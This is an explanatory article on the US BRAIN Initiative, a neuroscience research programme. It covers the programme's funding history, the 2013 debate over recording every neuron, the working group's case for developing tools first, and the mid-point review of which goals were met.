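# The US BRAIN Initiative: its plan to build tools first and the evidence on what it delivered

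## What the BRAIN Initiative is and how it has been funded

The BRAIN Initiative is a US government research programme that funds new ways to observe, map and control brain cells. BRAIN stands for Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies. President Barack Obama announced the programme in 2013. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, runs the largest part of it through ten of its institutes. Most of the money goes to university laboratories and research institutes through competitive grants.

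### The launch and the three plans

Obama presented the programme at the White House on 2 April 2013 and proposed spending about $110 million on it in fiscal 2014 (October 2013 to September 2014). Three agencies were to share the cost: NIH; the National Science Foundation, which funds basic science; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the Pentagon. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Kavli Foundation, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and other private organisations also made commitments. Kavli had already helped bring together the scientists behind a forerunner, the Brain Activity Map proposal of 2012. By the end of 2018, participants and affiliates also included the Food and Drug Administration, makers of medical devices such as Medtronic, and funders in Australia, Canada and Denmark.

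The announcement set a direction but left most of the programme's content open. NIH set up a working group, led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome, to work out the details. The group held public workshops and in June 2014 delivered BRAIN 2025, the report that set the goals, phases and costs of NIH's part of the programme. A second working group reviewed progress at the halfway point. On 21 October 2019, the NIH director's advisory committee endorsed that group's report, BRAIN 2.0, and a companion report on ethics, according to NIH's *Goals of ACD BRAIN Initiative Working Group 2.0 and Neuroethics Subgroup*.

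A third document, a road map for the next ten years, followed in November 2025. Outside neuroscientists had chaired the groups that wrote the first two. For the road map, John Ngai, who directs NIH's BRAIN office, surveyed about 100 researchers who work for the programme in some capacity and then sent the compiled answers to outsiders for comment, as the neuroscience news site The Transmitter reported in *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding*. This difference matters to anyone using the documents as evidence of how the programme has done.

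### Nerve cells and the tools for studying them

Nerve cells, or neurons, carry signals, and a human brain has tens of billions of them. Each receives signals from many others. When enough arrive close together, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane jumps and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the cell's output fibre to the synapses, the contact points with other cells. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more likely or less likely to produce a spike. A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out a function, such as keeping the eyes steady while the head turns.

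Biologists sort nerve cells into types by their active genes, shape, connections or electrical behaviour, and these criteria sometimes produce different groupings. A cell atlas catalogues the types in a brain and where they lie. A connectome maps which nerve cells connect to which, and through which synapses. Neither shows the brain at work. To make a detailed connectome, researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every fibre from one picture to the next.

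To do that, researchers have to measure living cells, and they mostly use two methods. In electrode recording, they place fine probes near nerve cells and detect the spikes directly. This gives excellent timing, but a probe picks up only the cells close to it, and researchers can seldom tell from the signal alone what type of cell produced it. In calcium imaging, they give the cells a gene for a protein that glows when calcium rises, which happens just after a cell produces a spike, and they film the glow through a microscope. One film can cover thousands of cells and show where each one sits. But the glow lasts many times longer than the spike, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Tissue also scatters light, which makes deep cells hard to film.

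With both methods, researchers can only observe cell activity. If some cells are active whenever a mouse turns left, they may be causing the turn or receiving signals about it from elsewhere. Optogenetics lets researchers test which. They give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch those cells on or off with light and see whether the behaviour changes.

Before 2013, brain scanners measured whole regions, each with a vast number of cells, while electrodes recorded cells singly or in small groups. Circuits fall in the wide gap between these scales, and the programme's planners wanted better instruments for studying them.

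### What the name commits the programme to

The initiative's full name, Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, commits the agencies to studying the brain by developing new technology, but it sets no endpoint. The Human Genome Project, which inspired the programme, had a clear one, which was to read the sequence. NIH describes BRAIN as a ten-year effort to speed up the development and use of tools, so as to improve fundamental understanding of the brain in health and disease. For that to happen, someone has to build the tools, other people have to use them, and their results have to explain something. Much of the public heard a further hope in the announcement, that the research would help people with Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, depression or brain injuries.

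Whether paying for tools first worked depends largely on whether one looks at instruments, understanding or treatments. Instruments are the easiest to judge, since anyone can count how many cells a probe records, but a better probe doesn't prove better understanding. Understanding was the programme's purpose, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Treatments are easy to count, but they often arrive decades after the research behind them, so a short list after thirteen years is weak evidence either way.

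It is also hard to tell whether a result came from this programme's money or would have come anyway. The Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were paying for similar work in the same years, and there is no comparison country that put discovery first and tools later over the same decade.

### Two streams of money

BRAIN's budget rose and then fell steeply, mostly because of how Congress arranged the payments. The budget is therefore a poor guide to whether the programme succeeded.

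NIH hoped to award $40 million through the BRAIN Initiative by the end of fiscal 2014, according to The Neurocritic's *BRAIN Initiative Funding Opportunites at NIH* (2013), a blog post on the first calls for applications. DARPA had separately announced $70 million over five years for work on deep brain stimulation, which treats brain disorders with current from implanted electrodes. Through 2019, NIH put about $1.3 billion into more than 700 awards. The initiative's annual budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

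NIH has funded BRAIN from two sources: base funding, which Congress sets each year in the NIH budget, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set in advance how much certain research programmes could receive each year. BRAIN's share under the Act was $1.511 billion, with the last instalment in fiscal 2026. The instalments varied widely; The Transmitter reports $91 million for 2025 and $195 million for 2026, compared with base funding of $230 million in each year. Base funding had not changed since 2023, so subtracting $230 million from the totals for the two earlier years in the table gives the Cures Act funding for those years.

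| Fiscal year | NIH budget for BRAIN | From the Cures Act | Base funding | Source for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about $40m (planned) | none | about $40m | The Neurocritic |
| 2023 | $680m | about $450m | about $230m | The Transmitter |
| 2024 | about $402m | about $172m | about $230m | The Transmitter, from a reported cut of $278m |
| 2025 | $321m | $91m | $230m | The Transmitter |
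| 2026 | $429m | $195m | $234m | The Transmitter |
| 2027 | not settled; about $234m if the base stays flat | none | not settled | calculated from the 2026 base |

Nearly all the change in funding since 2023 comes from the Cures column. At the peak, Cures money made up about two-thirds of the total. The drops of $278 million in 2024 and $81 million in 2025 match the falls in the Cures instalments. Of the $108 million increase in 2026, $104 million was a scheduled rise in the Cures instalment and only $4 million was new base funding. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) confirms this breakdown. Congress fixed the instalments when BRAIN was about three years old and had little to show, so they cannot reflect a judgement on its later results.

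NIH's total budget fell by 0.8% in 2024, its first decrease since 2013. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, attributes this mainly to the same cause, the lower sums in the Cures Act, in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. For 2025, lawmakers kept most of NIH at its 2024 level but let the Cures account drop to the amount in the 2016 law, which took a combined $280 million from brain research and precision medicine (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

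Still, Congress could have raised the base in 2024 and 2025 to make up the difference, and it did not. The base also seems to have been much larger in 2022, when The Transmitter reports that BRAIN received $468 million from NIH, apparently all of it base funding. If so, Congress roughly halved the base in the year the Cures money peaked, then kept it there as the Cures money declined. Congress seems more likely to have used the temporary money to free up ordinary funds than to have lost faith in the science, though the figures alone are not enough to establish its motive.

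In 2024, some researchers were told by email that NIH had deactivated their pending funding applications and that more recent proposals were unlikely to succeed.

The next drop could be proportionally larger. If the base stays the same now that the Cures money is gone, BRAIN would lose $195 million in fiscal 2027, or 45% of its budget. In March 2026 a group of 150 organisations, most of them scientific societies and patient charities, asked Congress for $468 million in base funding, the same as the 2022 figure. The House of Representatives' bill contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. It adds $62 million for the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, one of the institutes behind BRAIN, but for the institute as a whole. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 16 November, six weeks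 into fiscal 2027. The government was by then running on stopgap funding, which expires on 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes the final levels as still unsettled.

### Leadership and grant-making since 2025

The directors of two NIH institutes, the neurological institute and the National Institute of Mental Health, jointly lead the programme. *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, shows the 2026 Cures instalment split between the two institutes, with $97.5 million going to each. The mental health institute has had only an acting director since June 2024. Around the end of 2025, the Trump administration removed BRAIN's other co-director, Walter Koroshetz, as director of the neurological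 institute.

In early 2026, Joshua Sanes, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told The Transmitter that political appointees were replacing scientific leaders across the federal health agencies, so scientific criteria might no longer come first in funding decisions. He guessed that the United States would not reach the goals of the new road map within ten years if politics continued on the same course.

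Under a policy it has announced, NIH now pays for several years of some grants out of a single year's budget. A four-year grant paid this way takes from one budget the money that NIH would otherwise have spread over four, so the same appropriation starts fewer projects. This is one reason researchers were somewhat cautious about the 2026 increase.

Applicants have also had less time. On 31 August 2026 NIH published a call for its Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, which offers about $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators, and gave them 38 days to apply. A former recipient called the timetable "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The call requires close coordination and sharing within each team. Five weeks is little time for a new team to arrange this, so the deadline probably favours groups that already work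 together. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *BHI Monthly Funding Opportunity Highlights* (2026) lists the same call with a date in June 2028, which suggests there will be later rounds. The institute's list for November also includes another BRAIN call, for studies that use implanted devices to record from and stimulate the human brain.

Short deadlines have drawn attention in Congress, though not because of BRAIN in particular. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies the 2027 bill, directs all the agencies it covers to allow at least 60 days for most funding calls, "to the extent practicable".

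## The argument for building tools first

The plan NIH adopted grew out of a more radical proposal to record every spike from every neuron in a brain circuit. NIH's advisers kept the emphasis on instruments, dropped the requirement to record every spike, and added several goals that were not in the original proposal.

### The Brain Activity Map

In September 2011, 25 scientists met at Chicheley Hall, a country house in England, to discuss what neuroscience and nanoscience could do for each other. In the last session Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, proposed developing technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. Yuste (2017), in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, recalls that several people immediately objected that this was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce too much data to handle. George Church, a pioneer of the Human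 Genome Project, answered that critics had said the same about the genome, and that the project had finished ahead of time. This is a good answer to the charge of impossibility but a weaker one to the worry about data, because a record of brain activity, unlike a genome, has no natural end.

That evening Yuste, Church and three others drafted a white paper. *Neural Circuit Mapping Project* (Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues, 2012) proposed to record every spike in a circuit, infer its wiring from the record, and ultimately do this for all the neurons in a brain at once. They sent the draft to the White House science office, which replied with comments the same day and kept asking for more detail over the next year and a half.

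Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues made the scientific case in *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (*Neuron*, 2012). They argued from emergence, the idea that interactions among a system's parts can produce properties that no single part shows. A typical neuron makes synapses with thousands of others. The more widely a circuit spreads its connections, the more its cells duplicate one another's work and the less any one of them matters. Yet for decades researchers had used electrodes that picked up one neuron or a few, so they had described what single cells respond to. If the circuit works through patterns across many cells, they would have missed those patterns, much as a viewer would miss a television programme by watching one pixel. Yuste and Church (2014) later suggested that seeing a flower or recalling a childhood memory may be visible only in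 the joint activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons.

One candidate for such a pattern is an attractor, a state of activity that a network settles into and tends to return to after a disturbance. In 1982, John Hopfield published a mathematical model of networks whose cells feed signals back to one another. These networks settle into attractors and can store memories in them. Because each memory is a pattern of activity across the network, recording from one cell with an electrode would not reveal it.

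All this is a good reason to record many neurons at once, but it doesn't show that researchers need to record every one. A sample may be enough, just as a viewer can usually follow a film when only a tenth of the pixels, scattered across the screen, are visible.

In March 2013, a month after Obama had hinted at a brain project in the State of the Union address, a larger group published a shorter version of the proposal in *Science*. John Donoghue of Brown University, a member of the group, described the effort to The Brown Daily Herald, in *Researchers seek funds to map human brain* (2013), as "a bunch of scientists making a proposal to the government". In *The Brain Activity Map*, Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2013) expected researchers to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years, at least ten times as many by year ten, and a million by year fifteen, enough to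 cover the whole brain of a zebrafish or an area of cortex in a mouse. They also asked for tools to influence each neuron individually and listed understanding circuit function as a goal in its own right.

### What critics said in 2013

The most thorough criticism was *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*, a Scientific American essay by a neuroscientist whose group had begun to map the wiring of the mouse brain. The neuroscientist thought measuring every spike was an incoherent goal, however good the technology became.

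Spikes depend on input from outside the brain as well as on the network itself. To interpret a complete record of spikes, researchers would also need a record of everything the animal sensed and did, and because each animal has its own history, the measuring would never end. Even a complete record would not amount to knowing how the brain works, just as recording every English sentence a person speaks is not the same as knowing English. Scientists want to know what a brain would do under any conditions, and a record covers only the conditions that occurred.

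The essayist then argued that the proposers' own examples counted against them. The proposers had cited magnetism and superconductivity, which arise from the collective behaviour of particles. But physicists studied these phenomena on the large scale first and worked out the microscopic detail later. They can also derive the equation for sound from the conservation of mass and momentum without tracking individual molecules, because most of the detail makes no difference at larger scales. If brains are similar, recording every spike is the wrong way to look for their laws.

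This is a strong objection to "every", but the analogy is imperfect because neurons, unlike molecules in a fluid, are not interchangeable. They come in many types with particular connections, so more of the detail may matter.

The essay proposed mapping the wiring and measuring the physiology of single cells, from which one could in principle derive every spike. This would be much harder in practice. NIH's working group later pointed out that even a perfect wiring diagram does not define a circuit, because synapses differ in strength and chemical signals can change their effect from moment to moment. The essayist also unfairly compared the emergence argument to a belief in a mind separate from the body. The *Neuron* paper attributed emergent properties to interactions among neurons, and claimed only that the responses of individual cells had, in some cases, failed to predict them.

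Other critics focused on what the proposal left out. Those in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Weigh In on Obama's BRAIN Initiative* complained that it dealt with only one type of cell and neglected the network's architecture in favor of its activity. In *The big data problem*, Engert accepted that recording every neuron in an awake animal would be immensely useful, but thought it would be difficult to turn so much data into knowledge.

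### How the working group changed the proposal

The NIH working group had 15 scientific members, including its two chairs, and worked for 14 months. *The BRAIN Initiative* (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues, 2015), the members' own summary of their work, describes four summer workshops with invited experts, public comments, a town hall at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting, and talks with the presidents of clinical societies.

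Yuste writes that there was no conflict of interest because none of the originators still took part. None of the six people who signed the *Neuron* paper did, but three of the fifteen members, Donoghue, Karl Deisseroth and Terrence Sejnowski, had signed the *Science* version. Several members were also leading toolmakers: Deisseroth had helped create optogenetics, and Roger Tsien had developed the calcium indicators on which calcium imaging depends. People who have spent their careers removing technical obstacles may be quick to see them as the main problem, but they also know better than most what it takes to remove them.

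Still, the group changed the earlier proposal. Its report, NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), called the value of knowing every neuron's activity "a subject of debate" and set a looser goal of measuring activity with much more fidelity, over much larger stretches of space and time. Yuste describes the result as "agnostic on emergent properties". The group also added a census of cell types, covering both neurons and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), along with wiring maps, human neuroscience, and a goal of applying the new tools to actual problems. The plan now included most of what critics in 2013 had found missing.

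| Goal | What the working group asked for |
|---|---|
| 1. Cell types | A census of neurons and glia, with tools to reach each type in a living brain |
| 2. Maps | Wiring diagrams at every scale, from single synapses to the whole brain |
| 3. Recording | Better ways to monitor complete networks of neurons, over long periods and in all brain areas |
| 4. Control | Tools to activate or silence groups of neurons, to test whether their activity causes a behaviour |
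| 5. Theory and data analysis | New theories, models and statistical methods, from teams of experimenters and quantitative scientists |
| 6. Human neuroscience | Technology to study and treat the human brain, and research networks around patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons |
| 7. Integration | Using all of these together to explain how brain activity becomes thought, emotion, perception and action |

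The group wanted to be judged by the last goal. It wrote that the programme's most important outcome would be a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function.

The plan covered ten years from fiscal 2016. It emphasised technology in the first five years and combining technologies to make discoveries in the second five. The group recommended that NIH's spending rise to $400 million a year by 2020 and then run at $500 million a year through 2025, which comes to at most $4.5 billion. It acknowledged that it had done no detailed cost analysis and had based its estimate on the cost of related programmes. Actual budgets exceeded the recommendation in 2023 and fell short of it in 2024 and 2025.

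### Why circuits

The working group chose to focus on circuits rather than on genes and molecules, psychology, or particular diseases, and explained why under the heading "The Roads Not Taken". The main reason was the gap between recordings of single cells and scans of whole regions. A standard scan at the time divided the brain into cubes two millimetres across, each containing more than 600,000 cells. The group thought new methods would soon make it possible to study the level in between, the thousands to millions of neurons in a working circuit.

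It also argued from history that single-neuron recording, molecular neurobiology, brain scanning, the genetics of brain disorders and stem-cell research had each needed special support when they began, and that research on neural circuits now needed the same. BRAIN money was to supplement NIH's other neuroscience funding and leave research on specific diseases with the institutes that already ran it.

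The group nevertheless expected patients to benefit in the long run. It regarded epilepsy as a fault in circuits, and said that knowledge of the brain's movement circuits, together with new devices, had led to deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. It noted that psychiatry had gained no fundamentally new class of drugs since the 1970s, and blamed this largely on ignorance of brain circuits and how drugs act on them. The case is weaker for diseases that kill neurons. The group suggested that doctors might imitate the lost cells' effect on the rest of the circuit, which would relieve symptoms without treating the cause.

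Choosing to focus on circuits was a bet, because the largest gap in knowledge is not necessarily where the most useful answers lie. It was a reasonable bet for a programme that left the rest of NIH's neuroscience in place.

### The reasoning, step by step

The working group's argument for beginning with technology is spread over several chapters. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. What neuroscientists can discover depends to a large extent on which experiments are technically possible.
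2. Methods for mapping, recording and controlling neurons are improving fast, so money spent on them now should bring large gains.
3. A good tool serves many questions, including some that nobody has thought of yet.
4. Promising methods need sustained support before other laboratories can use them, and the market often does not provide it.
5. So a programme on the brain should weight its early years towards tools.

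**Technical limits.** Jorgenson and colleagues support this premise with the history of the microscope, which allowed Santiago Ramón y Cajal to lay the foundation for the view that the brain consists of separate cells. BRAIN 2025 also includes a less favourable example. In the 1980s researchers used voltage-sensitive dyes to watch a cluster of neurons in the sea slug *Aplysia* as it withdrew its gill, and saw more than 100 cells become active. Other experiments suggested that just a few of those neurons could control how the reflex changes with experience. The working group conceded that, some three decades later, it was still unclear whether the large group or the few mattered more. At least in this small circuit, recording most of the cells had not been enough to settle the question.

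The slug researchers may have lacked some other tool, such as a way to silence chosen cells one by one. But if every failure to understand counts as evidence of a missing instrument, nothing could count against the premise. A fair test would use an animal whose wiring is known and in which researchers can record nearly every neuron and control individual cells. If they still could not agree on how the animal produces a simple behaviour, something besides technology would be limiting their understanding. The group itself proposed part of this test when it asked for complete or near-complete recordings from a few small nervous systems.

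The group wrote that neuroscientists had recorded one cell at a time not long before 2014 and could now record hundreds. Calcium imaging could already record a large fraction of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, although not yet at high speed in a behaving animal. The number of neurons recorded at once with wired electrodes had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 500 to a million would take nearly eighty years. The Brain Activity Map's timetable therefore depended on faster progress, through either imaging or quite new methods.

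The faster tools were already improving, the better the investment looked, but the more likely it also was that the tools would have arrived without a new programme. The group did not discuss this tension. The premise would fail if progress stalled despite the money, but if progress merely continued at its earlier pace, the premise would hold and the case for a special programme would be weaker. Measurements of how far the instruments did improve are discussed below.

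**Many uses.** In its best-known comparison, the group likened scientists with the new recording technology to Galileo looking into the heavens with the first optical telescope. It expected them to find things that no one had planned to look for. The *Neuron* paper made a similar point by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the effect of a tool-driven revolution is to "discover new things that have ...".

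Dyson's claim is more limited than it seems, because new tools supply things to explain but not the explanations. When Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, this counted heavily against the old Earth-centred astronomy because Copernicus had worked out a rival system almost seventy years earlier. Without competing theories, the phases would have been a curiosity. Some neuroscientists worried that their own field would collect data without enough theories to test. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits* responded to the prospect of "a mountain of data" by asking bluntly what the question was. In 2021, *In Silico* argued that there would ideally be several theories for a brain activity map to decide between.

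It is easier to defend the claim of general usefulness for some tools than for others. A method for delivering a gene to one type of cell helps anyone who studies that cell, whatever their theory, while a huge recording of a mouse doing one task mainly helps researchers whose questions fit the task. Tools that few people besides their inventors use, or large datasets that other groups rarely reanalyse successfully, would be evidence against the premise.

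**The need for public money.** The working group's main example was the calcium indicator. Researchers published the first genetically encoded one in 1997. The GCaMP6 sensors, which used the same principle but were immensely more useful, came out about fifteen years later, after roughly five years of concentrated work that cost about $10 million. The group thought that faster support for turning a first demonstration into a mature tool could bring some research forward by decades. It also reported that companies with expertise in chip design had shown interest in making better electrodes but held back because the market was small.

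This may be the most persuasive part of the case, since it explains why a government programme should do something that scientists plainly want done. However, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did the work on GCaMP6 at its Janelia campus. The example shows that long-term funding can turn a clever idea into a standard tool, but also that NIH was not the only possible source of that funding.

Even if all four premises are true, engineers could still build the wrong tools by finishing them before anyone knows what the experiments require. The group therefore planned for the phases to overlap, describing the distinction between them as "not black and white". Discovery would guide technology from the start, toolmakers would test each method with its intended users, and technology development would continue to the end, perhaps peaking around the fifth year.

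### Where theory and behaviour stood

The working group made theory and data analysis a separate goal from the first year, so the plan is wrongly summarised, as it often is, as tools first, ideas later. The group warned that experimenters uninformed by theory might collect excellent data that settled nothing. It wanted theorists and statisticians to help design experiments, and suggested grants that would require an experimenter to work with one. It also asked for "equal effort" in analysing the new kinds of data.

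The group also called measurable behaviour an "indispensable anchor" for neuroscience, because behaviour is what the field has to explain. It preferred experiments on whole, behaving animals to work on isolated tissue.

In the part of BRAIN 2025 that covers deliverables, timetables and costs, theory takes up eleven pages, more than any other goal. Recording has nine and wiring maps eight. Page counts are a crude measure, but these don't suggest that theory was an afterthought. The budget figures of $400 million and $500 million are totals for the whole programme, so they don't show how much was meant for theory. The earliest grants suggest that theory had a lower priority. NIH turned the group's interim priorities into calls for proposals that focused on tools for visualising the brain in action, and these led to $46 million of new awards in fiscal 2014.

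Two features of the plan made it easy to neglect theory. Goal 5 combined theories of how the brain works with methods for processing data. A tools programme needs those methods, and an agency could spend heavily on them and report progress on the goal while doing almost nothing on theory. The preference for mixed teams, though sensible, also makes it hard to tell afterwards how much of a grant went to theory. Behaviour was in an even weaker position because it had a chapter in the scientific review but was not one of the seven goals, so nobody had to report on it separately.

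### Which targets had numbers

None of the seven goals in the working group's summary includes a number. The scientific review behind the goals is more specific in places, mostly where engineering is the obstacle.

The group's clearest target was for mapping the brain's wiring, where it proposed a 100- or 1,000-fold increase in throughput as a serious goal. Slicing the tissue was fairly quick, but imaging the slices took about ten times as long, and tracing the fibres took orders of magnitude longer still. The group identified image analysis as the bottleneck. It also expected researchers to be able to make a first tracing of key areas in human brains within ten years.

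For cell types, it offered a test of completeness rather than a count, based on whether the listed types add up to 100% of the cells. Jorgenson and colleagues added a ten-year aim of showing that a treatment can target one chosen cell type in humans. For recording, the review describes a path from hundreds of neurons at once to millions, but without staged dates like those in the Brain Activity Map. The chapters on control and theory describe improvements without giving figures. The control chapter could have included one, such as the number of cells that an experimenter can switch independently. It is hard to think of a useful number for theory, which was much closer to the programme's purpose.

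Even for recording, the group did not know what the right number was. It asked outright how researchers would know when they had recorded enough neurons to understand a mental process, and part of the answer turns on what statisticians call dimensionality. Suppose an experimenter records *N* neurons and writes their activity at time *t* as a list of *N* numbers, **x**(*t*). Often a much shorter list of *k* numbers, **z**(*t*), accounts for most of it:

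**x**(*t*) ≈ *W* **z**(*t*)

Here *W* is a fixed table of how strongly each neuron follows each of the *k* underlying patterns. In recordings of tens to hundreds of neurons, *k* had usually been far smaller than *N*. If that holds for whole circuits, recording a few hundred well-chosen neurons could reveal nearly everything that recording a million would. The group accepted that careful sampling would then matter far more than complete coverage.

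But *k* may have been small because the experiments were simple. A mouse that only turns left or right for a drop of water may use just a few of the patterns its brain can produce, and a short recording will capture even fewer. The group concluded that researchers needed richer tasks and longer recordings as well as more neurons. Recordings of a million neurons during a simple task could contain less information about how a brain works than recordings of a thousand while the animal explores, learns and changes its choices, so the number of neurons is a poor target by itself.

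The working group expected parts of its plan to become obsolete within several years as techniques and concepts changed. It recommended that a standing scientific advisory board revise the goals, and that scientists, patients and the public regularly evaluate whether the programme was still the most effective use of NIH's money.

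## What the official reviews found

The first working group wanted regular checks on whether the programme was still a good use of NIH's money. The most thorough check came at the halfway point, when a second group, led by Catherine Dulac of Harvard and John Maunsell of the University of Chicago, reviewed the plan goal by goal. Its report, NIH's *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (2019), is mostly favourable, but five chapters contain passages headed "Goals unmet", which are more informative than the praise.

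### How the reviewers worked

By the end of fiscal 2018, NIH had put nearly $1 billion into more than 550 BRAIN projects. The reviewers expected the programme to cost $4.9 billion in all, so they were judging it with about four-fifths of the money still to come. They started in April 2018 and held three public workshops, which covered human neuroscience, emerging opportunities, and how theory and experiment could inform each other. They also held three town halls and issued two open calls for comment.

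The reviewers consulted widely and then gave their expert judgement. They did not compare BRAIN grants with other grants or give a rule for deciding when a goal had been met.

The group's 16 scientists and six officials from federal agencies included people with ties to the programme. Two of the scientists, Karl Deisseroth and David Anderson, were reviewing a plan they had helped to write, BRAIN 2025. Two of the three town halls took place at the annual meeting of BRAIN's own investigators. The roster lists each member's university but not their grants, so it doesn't show how many of them BRAIN was funding. BRAIN had supported the work of at least one member, Elizabeth Hillman of Columbia. *Charting the Course for the Next Phase of the NIH BRAIN Initiative*, by the NIH institute heads Koroshetz, Gordon and colleagues, lists SCAPE, a fast microscopy method from her laboratory, among the advances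 that BRAIN funded.

Qualified judges with no ties to the programme would have been hard to find, because it had already funded hundreds of scientists. Still, praise from a panel with such ties is weak evidence. Its admissions of failure are stronger evidence, though they aren't free of self-interest either, since an unmet goal is a reason to ask for more money.

### The verdicts, goal by goal

| Priority area | Overall verdict in 2019 | What was still missing |
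|---|---|---|
| 1. Cell types | Progress "faster than anticipated" | Ways to reach chosen cell types in humans, other primates and rats; antibodies that recognise each type |
| 2. Maps | All major goals met | No unmet goals listed, but slow tissue processing and imaging |
| 3. Recording | Good progress, with electrode counts up from 10 to nearly 1,000 | Recording 1 to 10 million neurons in a behaving mammal; identifying cell types from electrode signals |
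| 4. Control | No goal fully met, but work under way on all of them | Precise control of single cells in freely moving animals and deep in the brain |
| 5. Theory and data analysis | Many goals achieved | A comprehensive theory of any brain system; links between small and large scales |
| 6. Human neuroscience | "Dramatic successes", mainly in technology | Research networks around patients; effective sharing of human data |
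| 7. Integration | Slow so far, as planned | No specific goals to check |

The chapters on areas 6 and 7 have no "Goals unmet" passage, so those two rows rest on the reviewers' general remarks.

The table is a poor measure of progress because standards seem to differ between chapters. The mapping chapter is the clearest example. The first group had asked for a 100- to 1,000-fold speed-up in analysing electron microscope images, and the reviewers reported a gain of that size. But the first group had also set a long-term goal of relating differences in wiring between individual animals to differences in their behaviour, which would take hundreds or thousands of animals. The field had plainly not met that goal, since the same chapter of BRAIN 2.0 reports that attempts to combine wiring with recordings of activity had covered only small regions of mammalian brains, or the brains of invertebrates.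 "All of the major goals" can therefore only mean the shorter-term ones, most of which concerned methods.

The reviewers judged progress on control more strictly. In 2014, researchers were only beginning to control single chosen cells in living mammals. Five years later they could control about 100 independently while filming the activity of the surrounding tissue, but the reviewers counted no goal as fully met. They proposed raising the number roughly tenfold each year, to 1,000 cells in the programme's sixth year and 10,000 in its seventh. This is one of the few targets in the report that an outsider could later check.

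The reviewers were most critical of parts of human neuroscience. They called the failure to set up collaborative clinical research networks a missed opportunity. They also wrote that NIH had spent "many tens of millions of dollars" on advanced medical devices from academic teams with little or no experience developing products.

### Capabilities and understanding

Despite the uneven marking, the verdicts show that researchers had mostly met the goals that required a new capability, such as profiling cells or speeding up image analysis, but had seldom met those that required an explanation. This difference appears even within single chapters.

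The programme's greatest success in 2019 was its work on cell types. Researchers had learned to measure which genes are active in individual cells, for vast numbers of cells at a time, and to group the cells by those genes. BRAIN 2025 had made agreeing on what defines a cell type the first task, but the reviewers still listed consensus as a goal. In the retina, groups based on genes match those based on shape and electrical behaviour very well. Elsewhere in the brain, there were clear cases of cells that had the same active genes but sent their fibres to different places. The reviewers asked whether the concept of a cell type is "even useful".

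They also asked what all this detail would explain. The visual cortex has more than 100 gene-based groups of cells, yet artificial neural networks can imitate many brain functions with a single generic kind of unit. Real brains might need many types to save energy, grow correctly or adjust their own activity, and an artificial network that does the same task as a brain may work differently. But until someone can show what a model gains by including the types, a longer list of them does not by itself explain the brain better.

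The reviewers came to a similar conclusion about recording. The first group had hoped that complete recordings from a few small animals would show how many neurons one needs to record to understand a behaviour. By 2019 researchers could film every neuron in a larval zebrafish or a roundworm during increasingly complex behaviour, but the reviewers described the question as "largely unanswered". Researchers had had little time to answer it with these tools, and the reviewers expected the work to produce estimates soon.

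In the theory chapter, the reviewers wrote that the area had "achieved many of its goals". They also wrote, "We do not yet have a comprehensive theory of any specific brain system." Both statements can be true because the goal covered data analysis as well as theory. Much of the progress they described was in software, such as programs for spike sorting, which means working out which neuron produced each pulse in an electrode's signal.

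The first group most wanted people to judge the programme by its seventh goal, integration. BRAIN 2025 gave examples of integration but set no short-term or long-term targets for it, and the reviewers decided not to draw up a full list either. So neither the plan nor the review contained a specific test for this goal.

This pattern supports only limited conclusions. The plan had put discovery mainly in the second five years, and NIH had deliberately given integration little money at first, so a review in 2019 was bound to find more tools than explanations. Goals about understanding also tend to be broader, and "explain how the brain makes decisions" is harder to finish than "make image analysis 100 times faster", regardless of which is funded first. Some capabilities were also missing, including the largest recordings and access to cell types in primates.

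The reviewers could also point to some gains in understanding. In the fruit fly, researchers found that the cells tracking the fly's heading form a ring attractor, a network in which one patch of activity moves around a ring of cells as the fly turns. This example is encouraging, though models that theorists had already developed for vision in mammals helped the researchers recognise the network.

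The evidence from 2019 therefore fits two accounts. The programme may have been on schedule, with explanations to follow, or the field may have been producing data faster than it could produce ideas. A second review at the end of the decade could have helped to decide between them.

### Which advances BRAIN paid for

The reviewers mainly described the state of the field, and some of the advances they admired came from outside BRAIN. One was Neuropixels, a probe that records hundreds of neurons at once. The reviewers acknowledged that BRAIN did not fund it. Its development cost at least $10 million and took five years or more. The Belgian company IMEC manufactured the probe, and private funders including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute and the Wellcome Trust supported the work.

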